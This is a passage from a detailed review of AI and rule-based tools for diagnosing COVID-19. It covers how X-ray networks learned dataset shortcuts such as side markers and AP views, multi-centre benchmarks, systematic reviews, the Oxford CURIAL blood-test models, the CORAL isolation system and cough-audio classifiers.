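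The same X-ray could also appear in several collections. The reviewers call collections assembled from others and released under a new name "Frankenstein datasets". One of these combined several datasets, one of which already contained another. A developer who trains on one collection and tests on another may therefore test the network on images it was trained on. If a fifth of the test images from infected patients are such copies, and the network gets all of them right, a true sensitivity of 70% produces a measured sensitivity of 76%. One team reported an external validation on a collection that included both datasets the team had trained on.

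A similar error occurs when images of the same patient appear in both the training set and the test set. The risk is greatest with CT, where some developers treat each slice of a scan as a separate example.

The choice of controls created an even easier shortcut. Sixteen of the 62 papers took their pneumonia controls from a collection of X-rays of children aged one to five, and most did not mention the children's ages. The COVID-19 patients were adults. A network can separate these groups by the size and shape of the chest, which is useless for diagnosis in an adult emergency department.

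Roberts and colleagues also describe a test in which Maguolo and Nanni removed the lungs from X-rays before giving them to a network. The network could still identify which collection an image came from, with AUCs between 0.92 and almost 1. It could also distinguish COVID-19 images from others with an AUC of 0.68, the same figure that BlueDocAI reached with complete X-rays in South Carolina. The patients were different, so the match is a coincidence, but the test shows that an AUC of that size is weak evidence that a program uses the lungs.

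### An experiment with two datasets

DeGrave and colleagues investigated what a network trained on such data uses to identify COVID-19. They trained DenseNet-121, a convolutional design that several published COVID-19 programs had used, separately on two datasets. They built Dataset I to resemble the data used for the best-known programs. In Dataset II, both groups of patients came from the Valencia region of Spain, which the researchers expected to reduce the confounding.

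The table shows the four collections, and its last column gives the share of X-rays taken from front to back (anteroposterior, or AP). Hospitals use this view for patients too ill to stand for the standard back-to-front view (posteroanterior, or PA).

| Dataset | Collection | Used for | Images | Patients | AP views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | GitHub-COVID, from publications and websites | Infected | 408 | 262 | 26% |
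| I | ChestX-ray14, from one US hospital | Uninfected | 112,120 | 30,805 | 40% |
| II | BIMCV-COVID-19+, from several Valencia hospitals | Infected | 1,596 | 1,015 | 58% |
| II | PadChest, from one Valencia hospital | Uninfected | 96,270 | 63,939 | 5% |

DeGrave and colleagues report that the networks were almost perfect on new images from the dataset they were trained on, but much worse on images from the other dataset. The AUC fell from 0.992 to 0.76, and from 0.995 to 0.70 when the training and test datasets were swapped. Since an AUC of 0.5 is chance, the networks lost between 47% and 60% of their advantage over guessing, which fits the paper's summary that half of the performance disappeared.

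The AP column suggests how this can happen. In Dataset II, a rule that labels every AP image as COVID-19 and ignores the lungs would have a sensitivity of 58% and a specificity of 95%, which gives an AUC of 0.77. In Dataset I, AP views are more common in the uninfected collection, so the same rule would do worse than chance. Drawing both groups from one region did not prevent this imbalance, because the Valencia collections came from different hospitals and periods.

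DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations for the fall in accuracy. One was that large networks might be more likely to pick up accidental patterns, but two simpler models lost as much accuracy. Case mix was a more serious explanation, because the figures in scientific papers tend to show visible pneumonia, while the Spanish hospitals had labelled patients by laboratory tests, regardless of how their lungs looked. The researchers therefore counted the Spanish images as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The gap in accuracy remained, so normal-looking lungs cannot explain this loss. *Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones*, a 2023 paper, cites a similar finding by Pedrosa and colleagues, whose programs did well within one collection and significantly worse across collections.

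### What the networks used besides the lungs

DeGrave and colleagues used three methods to find the shortcuts. They began with saliency maps, which show which parts of an image affect the score, as DeepCOVID-XR's heatmaps do. Their technique gradually blends an uninfected patient's X-ray into the one under study and adds up how much each pixel changes the score along the way. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, arrows that authors had drawn on published images, the corners of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely examine any of these for signs of COVID-19.

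To generate the images, the researchers trained one network to alter X-rays of uninfected patients until a second network could no longer distinguish them from the infected collection. Another pair of networks did the reverse. Training also penalized any failure to recover the original image after altering it in one direction and then back, which discouraged unnecessary changes. The altered images therefore show what separates the two collections. Some changes were medically sensible, such as making the lungs cloudier or clearer. Others added or removed the markers that label the patient's left or right side, or changed the brightness at the edges of the picture. The original classifiers usually gave an altered image the diagnosis of the collection it was made to resemble, so the alterations included most of the features these classifiers used.

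Neither method proves that a marker by itself changes the result, so the researchers tested this by swapping only the side markers between the X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The uninfected patient's score rose from about one in a million to about 50%. The infected patient's score fell from almost 100% to 98.7%, so the network would still have flagged this patient. To check whether any edit would have had the same effect, they also swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and very few of these moved the score as far.

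The researchers also moved the shoulders in an uninfected patient's X-ray to the top corners of the image, where they usually appeared in the collection from infected patients. The score rose only to about 0.8%, still a clear negative. The network was therefore combining several clues, some of them real signs of pneumonia. These figures come from a few example images, and the networks were the researchers' own reconstructions of published methods, so the experiment does not show how strongly any particular commercial program depended on markers.

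### Shortcuts that also work elsewhere

Testing a program at a new hospital exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Side markers often fail because each hospital has its own style, but other clues are much the same everywhere. DeGrave and colleagues trained networks to recognise the patient's sex and whether an X-ray was an AP or a PA view, and both abilities carried over well from one dataset to the other. If infected patients at both hospitals are more often men, or more often too ill to stand and so X-rayed in the AP view, a program can use these clues to score above chance at both.

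*Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection* (Harkness, Frangi and colleagues, 2024) reports that 83% of the infected patients' images in its British training data were AP views, compared with 65% of the others. Flagging every AP image as COVID-19 would give an AUC of 0.59 without any information from the lungs. A hospital gains nothing from this clue, because the staff who chose the AP view already knew that the patient was too ill to stand.

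DeGrave and colleagues conclude that their networks owed only a minority of their performance to real signs of COVID-19. They attribute half to shortcuts that failed on outside data and part of the rest to shortcuts that still worked there. The evidence for the second claim is weaker, because the experiments show that a network can detect sex and X-ray view (AP or PA) in both datasets but do not measure how much of the remaining accuracy came from these clues. Whatever the exact share, a good result at a second hospital is necessary but does not prove that a program detects pneumonia. Researchers can reduce the doubt by calculating accuracy separately for AP and PA images, since the view gives no information about the diagnosis within each group.

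### Ten designs with better data

If public collections were the main reason accuracy fell, the same designs should do better when trained on images from ordinary hospital care. Harkness and colleagues tested this by retraining ten published designs on 20,515 X-ray examinations from the UK's National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database, 8,337 of them from infected patients. Most were convolutional networks, but the others included a vision transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to one another.

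The examinations came from 25 hospital centres. The researchers had removed all images from the Leeds area to use Leeds Teaching Hospitals for external validation. They also added a public collection from a hospital in Granada, Spain. They counted a British X-ray as positive if the patient had a positive RT-PCR test between 14 days before and 28 days after the X-ray.

The table shows the range of AUCs for the ten designs and then the results for Xception, a convolutional network that had the highest AUC at all three sites. The specificities are calculated from the published sensitivity, precision and patient numbers.

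| | UK test set | Leeds | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 824 | 11,204 | 852 |
| Share infected | 33% | 16% | 50% |
| AUC, ten designs | 0.63–0.75 | 0.65–0.78 | 0.59–0.71 |
| AUC, Xception | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.71 |
| Sensitivity, Xception | 69% | 65% | 30% |
| Specificity, Xception | 71% | 77% | 95% |
| Positive predictive value, Xception | 53% | 34% | 86% |

Many of the original papers had reported AUCs above 0.90 for these designs. With the British data, none exceeded 0.75 even on the internal test set. The programs then performed almost as well in Leeds, and Xception did slightly better there. The largest drop therefore came when the researchers replaced the original data with more realistic data, before they tested the programs at a new hospital. Training on data from many hospitals probably helped the programs to work at another British one, but they were still inaccurate, and two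 out of three of Xception's positive results in Leeds were false.

The Granada results are harder to interpret. The AUC fell by only 0.07, but Xception's sensitivity more than halved while its specificity rose to 95%. This means infected and uninfected patients both scored lower than in Britain, so fewer of them reached the threshold of 0.5. One reason may be that every Granada image was a PA view. A network that had learned to associate AP views with infection would give them all lower scores.

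Other differences could have had the same effect. The Spanish hospital counted only X-rays taken within 24 hours of a positive test, used one type of scanner and selected the images by hand. Harkness and colleagues warn that the different labels limit the comparison. The result shows that the program and its threshold did not suit this collection, but not how much of the loss was due to the change of country.

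The Leeds result may also slightly overstate the network's accuracy. The researchers labelled all X-rays from before 2019 as negative, both in the national database and in Leeds. If older images look different because of older equipment or software, a network could use their age as a clue in both datasets.

### Which patients the programs missed

The infected patients' X-rays in the Granada collection were graded by severity. Xception missed 99% of the 76 patients whose images looked normal, about 94% of the mild cases, 70% of the moderate ones and 33% of the severe ones. A lower threshold would mainly have helped detect patients whose X-rays showed some sign of disease.

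Other lung diseases caused different errors. The hospital had recorded whether some Leeds patients had another kind of pneumonia. When the researchers left out those who did, Xception's AUC rose from 0.78 to 0.88. The paper also highlights a rise in precision from 34% to 98%, but this greatly overstates the improvement. The reported accuracy, sensitivity and precision together imply that the great majority of patients in this comparison had COVID-19, which raises precision by itself. The change in AUC is a better estimate of how much other pneumonias affect the program's performance.

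All ten designs did worse on patients who had other conditions visible on an X-ray, and the difference was statistically significant for nine. Xception's AUC also fell with smoking, from 0.79 for people who had never smoked to 0.73 for former smokers and 0.51 for current smokers, which is no better than chance. Lung damage from smoking could plausibly hide the signs of infection or resemble them. Emergency departments see many patients with damaged lungs, and doctors would most like a second opinion on these patients.

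The programs were generally more accurate for men than for women, significantly so in five of the ten designs, and they missed a larger share of infected women. This difference remained in most designs when the researchers removed patients with other pneumonias. The programs were most accurate for patients aged 50 to 74, the age group with the most COVID-19 cases in the training data. The best designs missed more infections in patients aged 75 and over, who were at greater risk of dying.

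The models also missed fewer infections in Black and Asian patients than in White patients. Xception's precision was 73% for Black, 52% for Asian and 37% for White patients, but much of the difference is due to how common infection was in each group. In the Leeds data, 52% of the X-rays from Black patients were positive, compared with 24% for Asian and 17% for White patients.

Harkness and colleagues suggest that the programs do better in groups that tend to have more severe COVID-19, such as men and ethnic minorities, because their X-rays show more signs of the disease. This is plausible for sex and ethnicity, but it does not explain why the programs missed infections in the oldest patients. The study did not compare men and women with equally severe disease, so the software may still be biased against women. Either way, a hospital that relied on such a program would send more infected women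 than infected men to an ordinary ward.

### Why cropping to the lungs did not help

Markers and image corners may mislead a network, so Harkness and colleagues tried removing them from the X-rays used by their three best designs. They trained a separate network to outline the lungs, checked doubtful outlines, cropped each X-ray to a rectangle around the lungs and retrained the designs on the cropped images. The outlines were accurate, so poor cropping is unlikely to explain the retrained designs' results.

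The cropped versions did slightly worse in Britain, but two of the three did slightly better in Granada. The researchers think the full-image versions had benefited from written annotations outside the lungs, which cropping removed. This would explain the small loss in Britain, where hospitals may annotate images in similar ways.

Most other clues remained, because they lie inside the rectangle. Saliency maps of the cropped images still highlighted breathing tubes, heart monitor wires and bones, all of which can reveal how ill or old a patient is. The heart's outline also remained. It looks larger in an AP view because the heart is further from the detector. The cropped version of Xception raised even more false alarms on AP images than the original.

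Cropping also did not remove the differences between men and women or between ethnic groups. Its effect on other pneumonias is unclear. In one comparison, the cropped version of Xception had an error rate of 51% in patients with other pneumonias, against 40% for the full-image version, but another comparison suggests that cropping may have helped distinguish these patients from those with COVID-19. Earlier studies had reported better results from cropping. According to Harkness and colleagues, however, those studies typically trained the outlining network on the same images as the diagnostic network, which a hospital could not do with new patients.

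### What the systematic reviews found

Shortcuts are one of several reasons why a published accuracy can be too high. Reviewers often check for these problems with PROBAST, a checklist for studies of prediction models. It covers how the researchers chose participants, what information the model used, how they decided who had the disease and how they analysed the results. A high risk of bias means that the reported accuracy is probably too high and that the study has not shown whether the program works.

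*Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020), published and updated in the BMJ, is the best-known review of this kind. Its first preprint, from March 2020, covered 31 models and rated every one at high risk of bias. The final version, from 2022, covers 731 models and validations, including 125 for diagnosis, 75 of which use images. By then the team had stopped assessing diagnostic models, because tests had become widely available after the summer of 2020. The final ratings of 29 models or validations at low risk of bias, 32 at unclear risk and 545 at high risk therefore apply only to prognosis, such as predicting who will die or need intensive care.

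Two other reviews give a better picture of diagnosis from images. *Machine Learning Models for Image-Based Diagnosis and Prognosis of COVID-19* (Montazeri, ZahediNasab and colleagues, 2021) assessed 44 studies from the first months of the pandemic, 40 of them about diagnosis. The review's text describes all 44 as high-risk, although its detailed ratings list three as unclear. Only a handful of the models had been externally validated.

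Roberts and colleagues rated 55 of their 62 papers at high risk of bias in at least one area and could not rule out bias in the other seven. Forty-eight papers reported only internal validation. Of the 37 deep-learning papers that passed the review's quality screening, 23 gave no confidence intervals and 26 did not describe the patients in their training and test sets. Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was ready for clinical use.

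That verdict is strict, and some of the reasons concern reporting more than accuracy. The reviewers read 320 papers in full and excluded 258 before the detailed assessment, mostly for not explaining their methods well enough for others to repeat them. They admit that this excluded several good papers published in leading journals. They also gave a poor rating for sample size to any model with fewer than 500 COVID-19 images, though they acknowledge that nobody knows how many images a deep network needs. A hospital choosing a program in 2020 could not have relied on this literature, but the review does not prove that every program in it would have failed.

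### Remedies and their limits

Better data collection addresses the cause most directly. Developers can collect data from infected and uninfected patients at the same hospitals, in the same months and with the same equipment, so that a program can't infer the diagnosis from the source. DeepCOVID-XR came closer to this than the programs built from public collections, because its developers used their own health system's patients. It kept an AUC of 0.90 at a hospital that had supplied no training images. But the Valencia dataset showed that "similar" sources are not enough. The British results show that more representative data can lower reported accuracy without raising actual accuracy, since the best AUC was still only 0.78.

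Some technical methods are designed to prevent a network from relying on an image's source. In unsupervised domain adaptation, training penalises any feature that reveals which collection an image came from. DeGrave and colleagues point out that this cannot work when one collection contains only infected patients and the other only uninfected ones. Every useful sign of pneumonia then also reveals the collection, so training would remove it along with the shortcuts. Statistical adjustment for age, sex or view requires records of these details, which many public collections lack. It also requires both infected and uninfected patients in each category for comparison.

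Another remedy is to test for shortcuts after training. Roberts and colleagues recommend running a program on X-rays from before the pandemic, where every COVID-19 alarm must be false. This can reveal a program that flags any pneumonia, but it cannot show whether the program finds real infections. Swapping markers between X-rays gives strong evidence of whether a program relies on them, but researchers have to suspect a shortcut before they can test for it.

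DeGrave and colleagues also want developers to check which image features their networks use before any hospital installs the networks. Saliency maps can raise suspicions, as they did with the side markers, but they are less helpful when a highlighted area has two possible explanations. In the British study, the bright outline around the heart might reflect nearby disease or just the AP view.

Changing what the programs are trained to detect might help more than changing the network. DeGrave and colleagues suggest training them to measure how much of the lung looks abnormal, because an image may not show whether the patient is infected. Harkness and colleagues propose a separate label for lasting changes after an earlier infection. Xception raised the most false alarms on X-rays taken one to five days outside the period that counted as positive, and some of these X-rays probably showed real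 COVID-19 damage but were labeled negative. Harkness and colleagues also recommend using symptoms, exposure and medical history along with the image. Neither study tested these proposals, but the Chinese CT program described earlier was more accurate with clinical information.

A hospital can also adjust the threshold using its own patients. In Granada, a lower threshold would have raised Xception's sensitivity above 30% but reduced its specificity below 95%. With an AUC of 0.71, however, any threshold that caught most infected patients would also have flagged many uninfected ones.

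## Diagnosis from symptoms, blood tests and sound

Some infected patients with clear lungs still have a fever, an infected relative or an unusual blood count. Hospitals collect most of this information within an hour of a patient's arrival, so software that uses it could assess almost every patient without a scan. But many other illnesses also cause fever and unusual blood counts.

### Symptoms and scores

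Single symptoms are poor evidence of COVID-19. A review of the literature up to June 2021 covered 42 prospective studies with 52,608 participants. In the median study, 27% of participants were infected.

The table shows how much each symptom changes that starting figure. The likelihood ratio is the share of infected people who have the symptom divided by the share of uninfected people who have it. Multiplying the starting odds of infection by this ratio gives the odds for someone with the symptom.

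| Symptom | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | Probability of infection, starting from 27% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cough | 62% | 45% | 1.14 | 30% |
| Fever | 38% | 75% | 1.52 | 36% |
| Fatigue | 40% | 74% | 1.52 | 36% |
| Shortness of breath | 23% | 76% | 0.96 | 27% |
| Loss of smell or taste | 39% | 92% | 4.99 | 65% |

Only loss of smell or taste raises the probability of COVID-19 much, and about 60% of infected people did not have it. A sore throat slightly lowers the probability, because it more often comes from another infection. These figures also depend on who took part. Most participants had come for a test because they felt ill, so many of those without COVID-19 also had a cough. In a random sample of the population, a cough would probably be more informative.

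A score can combine several weak signs. *Clinical prediction rule for SARS-CoV-2 infection from 116 U.S. emergency departments 2-22-2021* (2021) describes one that needs no laboratory or X-ray. It uses 11 answers from the patient, a temperature and a blood oxygen reading. The method, logistic regression, multiplies each item by a weight, adds the products and a constant to get a total *s*, and turns this into a probability:

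probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s))

A weight of 1.6 for a yes-or-no symptom, for example, multiplies the odds of infection by about five, about the same as loss of smell or taste in the table. The rule had an AUC of 0.80 both in the patients used to build it and in a validation sample. This is close to CAD4COVID-XRay's result in the Netherlands, but the two were tested on different patients. A simpler version gives each item positive or negative points, which staff could add up without a computer.

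Some scores that also used exposure, travel or the local rate of recent cases reached a sensitivity of 90%. But exposure and local rates change quickly in an outbreak, so developers would have to keep updating the weights.

### Rules for patients who test negative

Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston built a rule-based system for the narrower problem of deciding when patients with suspected COVID-19 could leave isolation. Because a negative swab does not exclude the disease, infectious disease specialists had been reviewing each patient individually first. In early April 2020 there were more than 100 such patients a day. *Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Diagnostic Clinical Decision Support* (Dugdale, Rubins and colleagues, 2021) describes the replacement, CORAL (COvid Risk cALculator). The specialists agreed on its scoring rules through a structured series of consultations, drawing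 on more than 4,500 hours of individual reviews.

CORAL is part of the hospital's electronic record. It requires at least one negative RT-PCR or similar test and a chest image from the past three days. The clinician fills in a form about symptoms, contact with confirmed cases, living conditions and the findings on the X-ray or CT scan. After two negative tests, the form also covers reasons to doubt COVID-19, such as another diagnosis that explains the illness.

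The program then calculates a score, which the clinician does not see. If the score is below a set threshold, the program ends the patient's isolation; if it is above, the program displays orders for more tests, such as a second swab, a CT scan or a sample from the lower airways. If doctors cannot do these tests, or the signs still strongly suggest COVID-19 after two negative results, the program refers the case to a specialist.

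In 1,580 cases, staff first used CORAL after one negative test. It cleared 1,034 of these patients and recommended a second swab for the other 546. Clear lungs on X-ray were more common in the cleared patients than in the others (59% against 18%), and shortness of breath was less common (15% against 51%). Fever was about equally common in both groups. After two negative tests, CORAL initially sent only 27 of 723 cases to a specialist, and 20 of those had a CT scan typical of COVID-19.

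The table compares the two months before CORAL with the two months after it.

| | 18 March–19 May 2020 | 27 May–28 July 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Second test after a first negative result | 67% | 54% |
| Further tests after two negative results | 30% | 19% |
| Mean time from last negative result to end of isolation | 11.5 hours | 5.3 hours |
| Mean total time in isolation | 36.1 hours | 19.0 hours |
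| Specialists' time spent on reviews, per day | 68.7 hours | 3.1 hours |

The effect of CORAL is hard to separate from that of other changes. The share of newly admitted suspected patients who had COVID-19 fell from 29% to 3%. Dugdale and colleagues adjusted for this and still found that isolation was 19.5 hours shorter, but could not adjust for the arrival of faster laboratory tests.

In the last weeks before CORAL, specialists had also stopped seeking out cases and waited for doctors to request a review. Patients spent longer in isolation even though infections were falling. Dugdale and colleagues take this as evidence that falling infections do not explain the later improvement. But CORAL therefore replaced an unusually slow arrangement, which makes the gain look larger. The saving in specialists' time is more convincing, because it began as soon as the hospital introduced the system.

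Massachusetts General Hospital's *Diagnostic Algorithm Supports Evaluation of Hospitalized COVID-19 Patients After Initial Negative Test* reports that the share of patients who had a second test fell from 67% to 54% with CORAL, a drop of about a fifth. The paper also says that CORAL led to repeat tests being recommended "47% less often", but that figure is the fall in the odds.

The safety evidence is encouraging but limited. After CORAL ended isolation in 2,232 cases, doctors retested 433 of the patients within two weeks. One tested positive, nine days after the first negative result. The other four-fifths had no further test, and few people in the hospital were infected at the time, so the study does not show how many infected patients CORAL would clear during a wave.

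Rules can also help earlier, when doctors order the first test. Luu (2021) describes decision support for choosing the right COVID-19 test during shortages, when eligibility depended on complicated patient criteria.

### Why routine blood tests contain a signal

Different infections change the blood in different ways. Bacterial infections often raise the white blood cell count, while COVID-19 alone usually does not. *Machine learning is the key to diagnose COVID-19* (Gangloff, Rafi and colleagues, 2021) compared 106 COVID-19 patients with 430 others, all admitted to a hospital in Rennes, France, with possible COVID-19 symptoms. On average, the COVID-19 patients had fewer platelets and fewer lymphocytes, a type of white blood cell. They also had less lactate, which can rise when a severe bacterial infection disrupts the circulation.

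The two groups' results overlapped, so no single measurement was enough to tell them apart. Models that combined the blood results with symptoms had AUCs of 0.73 to 0.77. Adding the RT-PCR result gave an AUC of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for RT-PCR alone, but this gain is uncertain because the test set had only about 107 patients. The researchers also counted some patients with negative swabs as infected if they had a typical CT scan and their doctor strongly suspected COVID-19. The doctors probably based that suspicion partly on symptoms that the model also used.

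### How the Oxford models learned to rule out COVID-19

The best-tested blood models are the CURIAL series from Oxford. Soltan, Kouchaki and colleagues trained and tested the first one on the records of adults who came to Oxford's four teaching hospitals (*Rapid triage for COVID-19 using routine clinical data for patients attending hospital*, 2020). The 437 infected patients had positive RT-PCR results from the first months of the pandemic. The 114,957 controls all came before December 2019, so none could have had COVID-19. The researchers left out 40,295 patients from the pandemic who had tested negative or had no test. This avoided labelling infected patients as controls, but the model could partly rely on other differences between the two periods, such as who came to hospital during a lockdown.

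The model used blood counts, other routine blood tests, blood gases and vital signs such as temperature and breathing rate. Some patients were missing measurements, so the researchers tried filling the gaps with the average for all patients, the median, or the average for the patient's age group. The choice made little difference to the results.

The most accurate method, XGBoost, builds many small decision trees in sequence. Each tree sorts patients by simple rules, such as whether a blood count is below a certain level, and each new tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones. The trees' combined output is the score. During training, the AUC was 0.90 with blood tests alone, 0.82 with vital signs alone, and 0.93 with all the measurements. The most influential measurements included two rare types of white blood cell (eosinophils and basophils), C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation),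 and how much oxygen the patient needed.

The team set thresholds meant to catch 70%, 80% or 90% of infected patients. In the Oxford data set aside for testing, the 80% threshold caught 77% of infected patients and correctly cleared 96% of the controls. The aim was to rule out COVID-19, so that patients below the threshold could go to an ordinary ward while the others waited for RT-PCR.

The team then applied the model to 3,326 patients who came to the hospitals between 20 April and 6 May 2020. The AUC was 0.88, down from 0.94 in the first test. Soltan and colleagues suspected that the drop was partly due to missed infections among the patients counted as uninfected. When they replaced this group with similar patients from before the pandemic, the AUC rose to 0.96. But the replacement also brought back any other differences between the two periods, which could have raised the AUC, so 0.88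 is the safer estimate.

### At other hospitals

*Real-world evaluation of rapid and laboratory-free COVID-19 triage for emergency care* (Soltan, Yang and colleagues, 2022) tested two simpler models, trained on data from 701 infected patients and the same controls. CURIAL-Lab uses common blood tests and vital signs. CURIAL-Rapide needs only vital signs and a full blood count, which a bedside machine can produce in ten minutes. This time, the team filled in missing values using only the median from the training data.

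The table shows sensitivity followed by specificity.

| Patients | Infected | Sensitivity the threshold was meant to give | CURIAL-Lab | CURIAL-Rapide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,857 in Oxford, second wave | 8.8% | 80% | 73%, 87% | 75%, 79% |
| 37,896 in Portsmouth | 5.3% | 90% | 84%, 71% | 84%, 64% |
| 1,177 in Bedfordshire | 12.2% | 90% | 74%, 85% | 74%, 82% |

At these two outside hospital groups and a third in Birmingham, the AUCs ranged from 0.84 to 0.88. The models therefore kept their accuracy at new hospitals much better than many of the image programs did. In the Oxford test, they detected about the same share of infections in patients well enough to go home as in those admitted to ordinary wards, whereas X-ray programs tend to miss mild cases. Error rates across the outside hospitals were not consistently higher for either sex or any ethnic group, although 22% of patients in Portsmouth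 had no recorded ethnicity.

The thresholds worked less well at other hospitals. A hospital in Bedfordshire using them would have missed one in four infected patients, rather than the expected one in ten. The researchers suggest that differences in the confirmatory tests may explain this.

In Portsmouth, CURIAL-Rapide would have cleared about 611 of every 1,000 patients, including about 9 with COVID-19. About 1 in 70 cleared patients would therefore have been infected, compared with 1 in 19 of all patients. The system would also have wrongly flagged about 345 of every 1,000 patients as possible COVID-19 cases.

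The team also compared the models with rapid antigen tests in 3,207 patients admitted in Oxford. The antigen test caught only 57% of infections but had a specificity of 99.8%. Flagging anyone with a positive result from either the antigen test or CURIAL-Rapide raised the sensitivity to 88%, but for each extra infection it caught, it would also have sent about five uninfected patients to wait in an area with extra precautions. Soltan and colleagues describe this combination as at least as good as antigen tests alone, which is true only of its sensitivity.

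### The emergency department pilot

From February to May 2021, the team ran CURIAL-Rapide in the emergency department of Oxford's John Radcliffe Hospital, using two bedside blood analysers. They enrolled 520 patients who needed a bed, between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. CURIAL-Rapide results were available a median of 45 minutes after arrival, compared with 61 minutes for antigen tests and 7 hours 37 minutes for RT-PCR.

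The researchers did not show doctors the predictions, to avoid influencing care. The pilot therefore measured how early a result could be available, not whether patients reached the right ward sooner.

Infections had become rare by then, and only 10 of the 436 patients with an RT-PCR test were positive. The reported sensitivity of 87.5% (95% interval 53% to 98%) corresponds to detecting seven of eight patients, although ten had tested positive. The missed patient had no symptoms and a negative antigen test. Ten days earlier, the same person had tested positive on all three tests, so the later RT-PCR may have detected harmless remains of the virus.

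The doctors' first impressions had wrongly placed 53 uninfected patients in the "suspected" group. CURIAL-Rapide correctly cleared 31 of them, which the paper presents as a way to reduce pressure on the hospital. However, the model's specificity was 85.4% and the doctors' was 85.1%, so the model must have wrongly flagged about 52 uninfected patients, including about 30 whom the doctors had correctly cleared. Replacing the doctors' judgement with the model would have isolated almost as many uninfected patients, though many of them would have been different people.

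Isolating only the patients flagged by both would have cut the false alarms to about 22, but a hospital doing this would miss any infection that either one missed. Eight infected patients are too few to show how often that would happen. *Mitigating machine learning bias between high income and low–middle income countries*, a later paper by the same group, proposes a similar tool for a hospital in Vietnam, where RT-PCR remains slow.

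### Coughs and voices

A test that needed only a phone would be cheaper still. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) found 93 papers that reported promising results from respiratory sounds, 44 of them with an AUC or F1 score above 0.90. The team then ran a much larger test for the British government, and Coppock and colleagues published the final version in 2024.

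Between March 2021 and March 2022, 67,842 adults in England recorded themselves coughing, breathing out sharply and reading a sentence aloud. All had a recent RT-PCR result, and 23,514 were infected. The software turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how loud each pitch is over time. The best-performing network had learned general sound patterns from about two million other clips before the researchers trained it to separate infected from uninfected people. When tested on the spoken sentence from randomly selected volunteers held back from training, it had an AUC of 0.85.

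How the volunteers were recruited explains most of this result. Many came from the national testing service, which mainly tested people who had reported symptoms. Others came from a survey of randomly chosen people, and a larger share of these were uninfected. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, but only 27% of the uninfected ones did. Asking whether someone had any symptoms would also have given an AUC of 0.85. A network could therefore score well by picking up signs of a blocked nose or a sore throat, without detecting anything specific to COVID-19.

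To remove this advantage, the researchers built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matched by age, gender, recruitment route, asthma and symptoms such as cough and sore throat. The network's AUC fell sharply for every type of recording.

| Recording | AUC, random selection | AUC, matched groups |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken sentence | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Three coughs | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| One cough | 0.79 | 0.56 |
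| Sharp breaths | 0.75 | 0.58 |

Also training the network on matched groups raised the sentence result only to 0.64. Some of the remaining performance may reflect unreported symptoms or where people made the recordings. Two exploratory analyses gave some support to this explanation, but Coppock and colleagues do not consider them conclusive.

Matching is a strict test, because a screening tool that only detected symptoms could still be useful. The researchers therefore also simulated the general population, with symptoms in 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people. A model that used reported symptoms and personal details, such as age, had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.73 for sound. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.79, a small but statistically clear improvement. On another research group's recordings, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 for symptoms and 0.68 for sound.

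To judge whether the small improvement mattered in practice, the researchers weighed infections prevented against the burden of isolation. In the simplest version of their calculation:

net benefit per person = R × (share correctly flagged) − c × (share flagged)

Here R is the number of people an infected person would otherwise infect, and c is the burden of isolating one person, measured in infections. Suppose 1,000 people, 20 of them infected, answer a question about symptoms. With the shares above, 13 infected and 196 uninfected people report symptoms. If R is 1 and c is 0.02, isolating all 209 gives a net benefit equivalent to preventing about 9 infections. If c is 0.2, isolating them gives a net loss equivalent to about 29 infections. Adding sound to the symptoms model helped for only some of the values the researchers tried.

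### Which decisions each input could support

The table compares the main tools. The accuracy figures come from different groups of people, so they allow only a rough comparison.

| Input | Speed | Extra cost | Accuracy | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported symptom | Minutes | Almost none | Sensitivity 65%, specificity 80% (simulated population) | Deciding whom to test first |
| Symptoms, exposure, chest image and negative swab (CORAL) | Once the swab and image results are available | Little, if the hospital already does these tests | Sensitivity not measured | Ending isolation or ordering more tests |
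| Blood count and vital signs (CURIAL-Rapide) | 45 minutes from arrival | About £9 per sample | Sensitivity 74–84%, specificity 64–82% (Portsmouth and Bedfordshire) | Deciding who waits in a separate area for RT-PCR |
| Spoken sentence | Minutes | Little, if the person has a phone | AUC 0.73 (simulated population) | Little that a symptom questionnaire could not do |

CURIAL-Rapide is the best-supported new source of diagnostic information, but it is useful mainly where RT-PCR takes many hours. In hospitals with enough bedside PCR machines like the one in Southampton, it saves only about an hour and misses far more infected patients than PCR does. Elsewhere, its value depends on whether doctors would send a coughing patient to an ordinary ward because of a negative score. The Oxford pilot could not test this.

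## Clinicians' accuracy with and without the tool

Whether a doctor acts on a negative score depends on how they weigh it against other evidence. Researchers investigate this with reader studies, in which clinicians judge similar cases with and without a tool's help. These studies measure the accuracy of the clinician's final answer, which can be better or worse than the tool's.

### Why the tool's accuracy is not enough

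The same program can produce very different results depending on what the radiologist does when the two disagree. In the DeepCOVID-XR study, the radiologists together had a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%, and the program had 71% and 92%. If a radiologist with these figures used the program, and the two made their mistakes independently, flagging every patient whom either would flag would raise sensitivity to 91% but lower specificity to 82%. Flagging only patients whom both would flag would lower sensitivity to 50% but raise specificity to 99%.

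The real range is probably narrower, because infected patients with clear lungs are hard for both the radiologist and the tool to diagnose. To do better than either rule, the radiologist has to accept the tool's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, without knowing in advance whether it is right.

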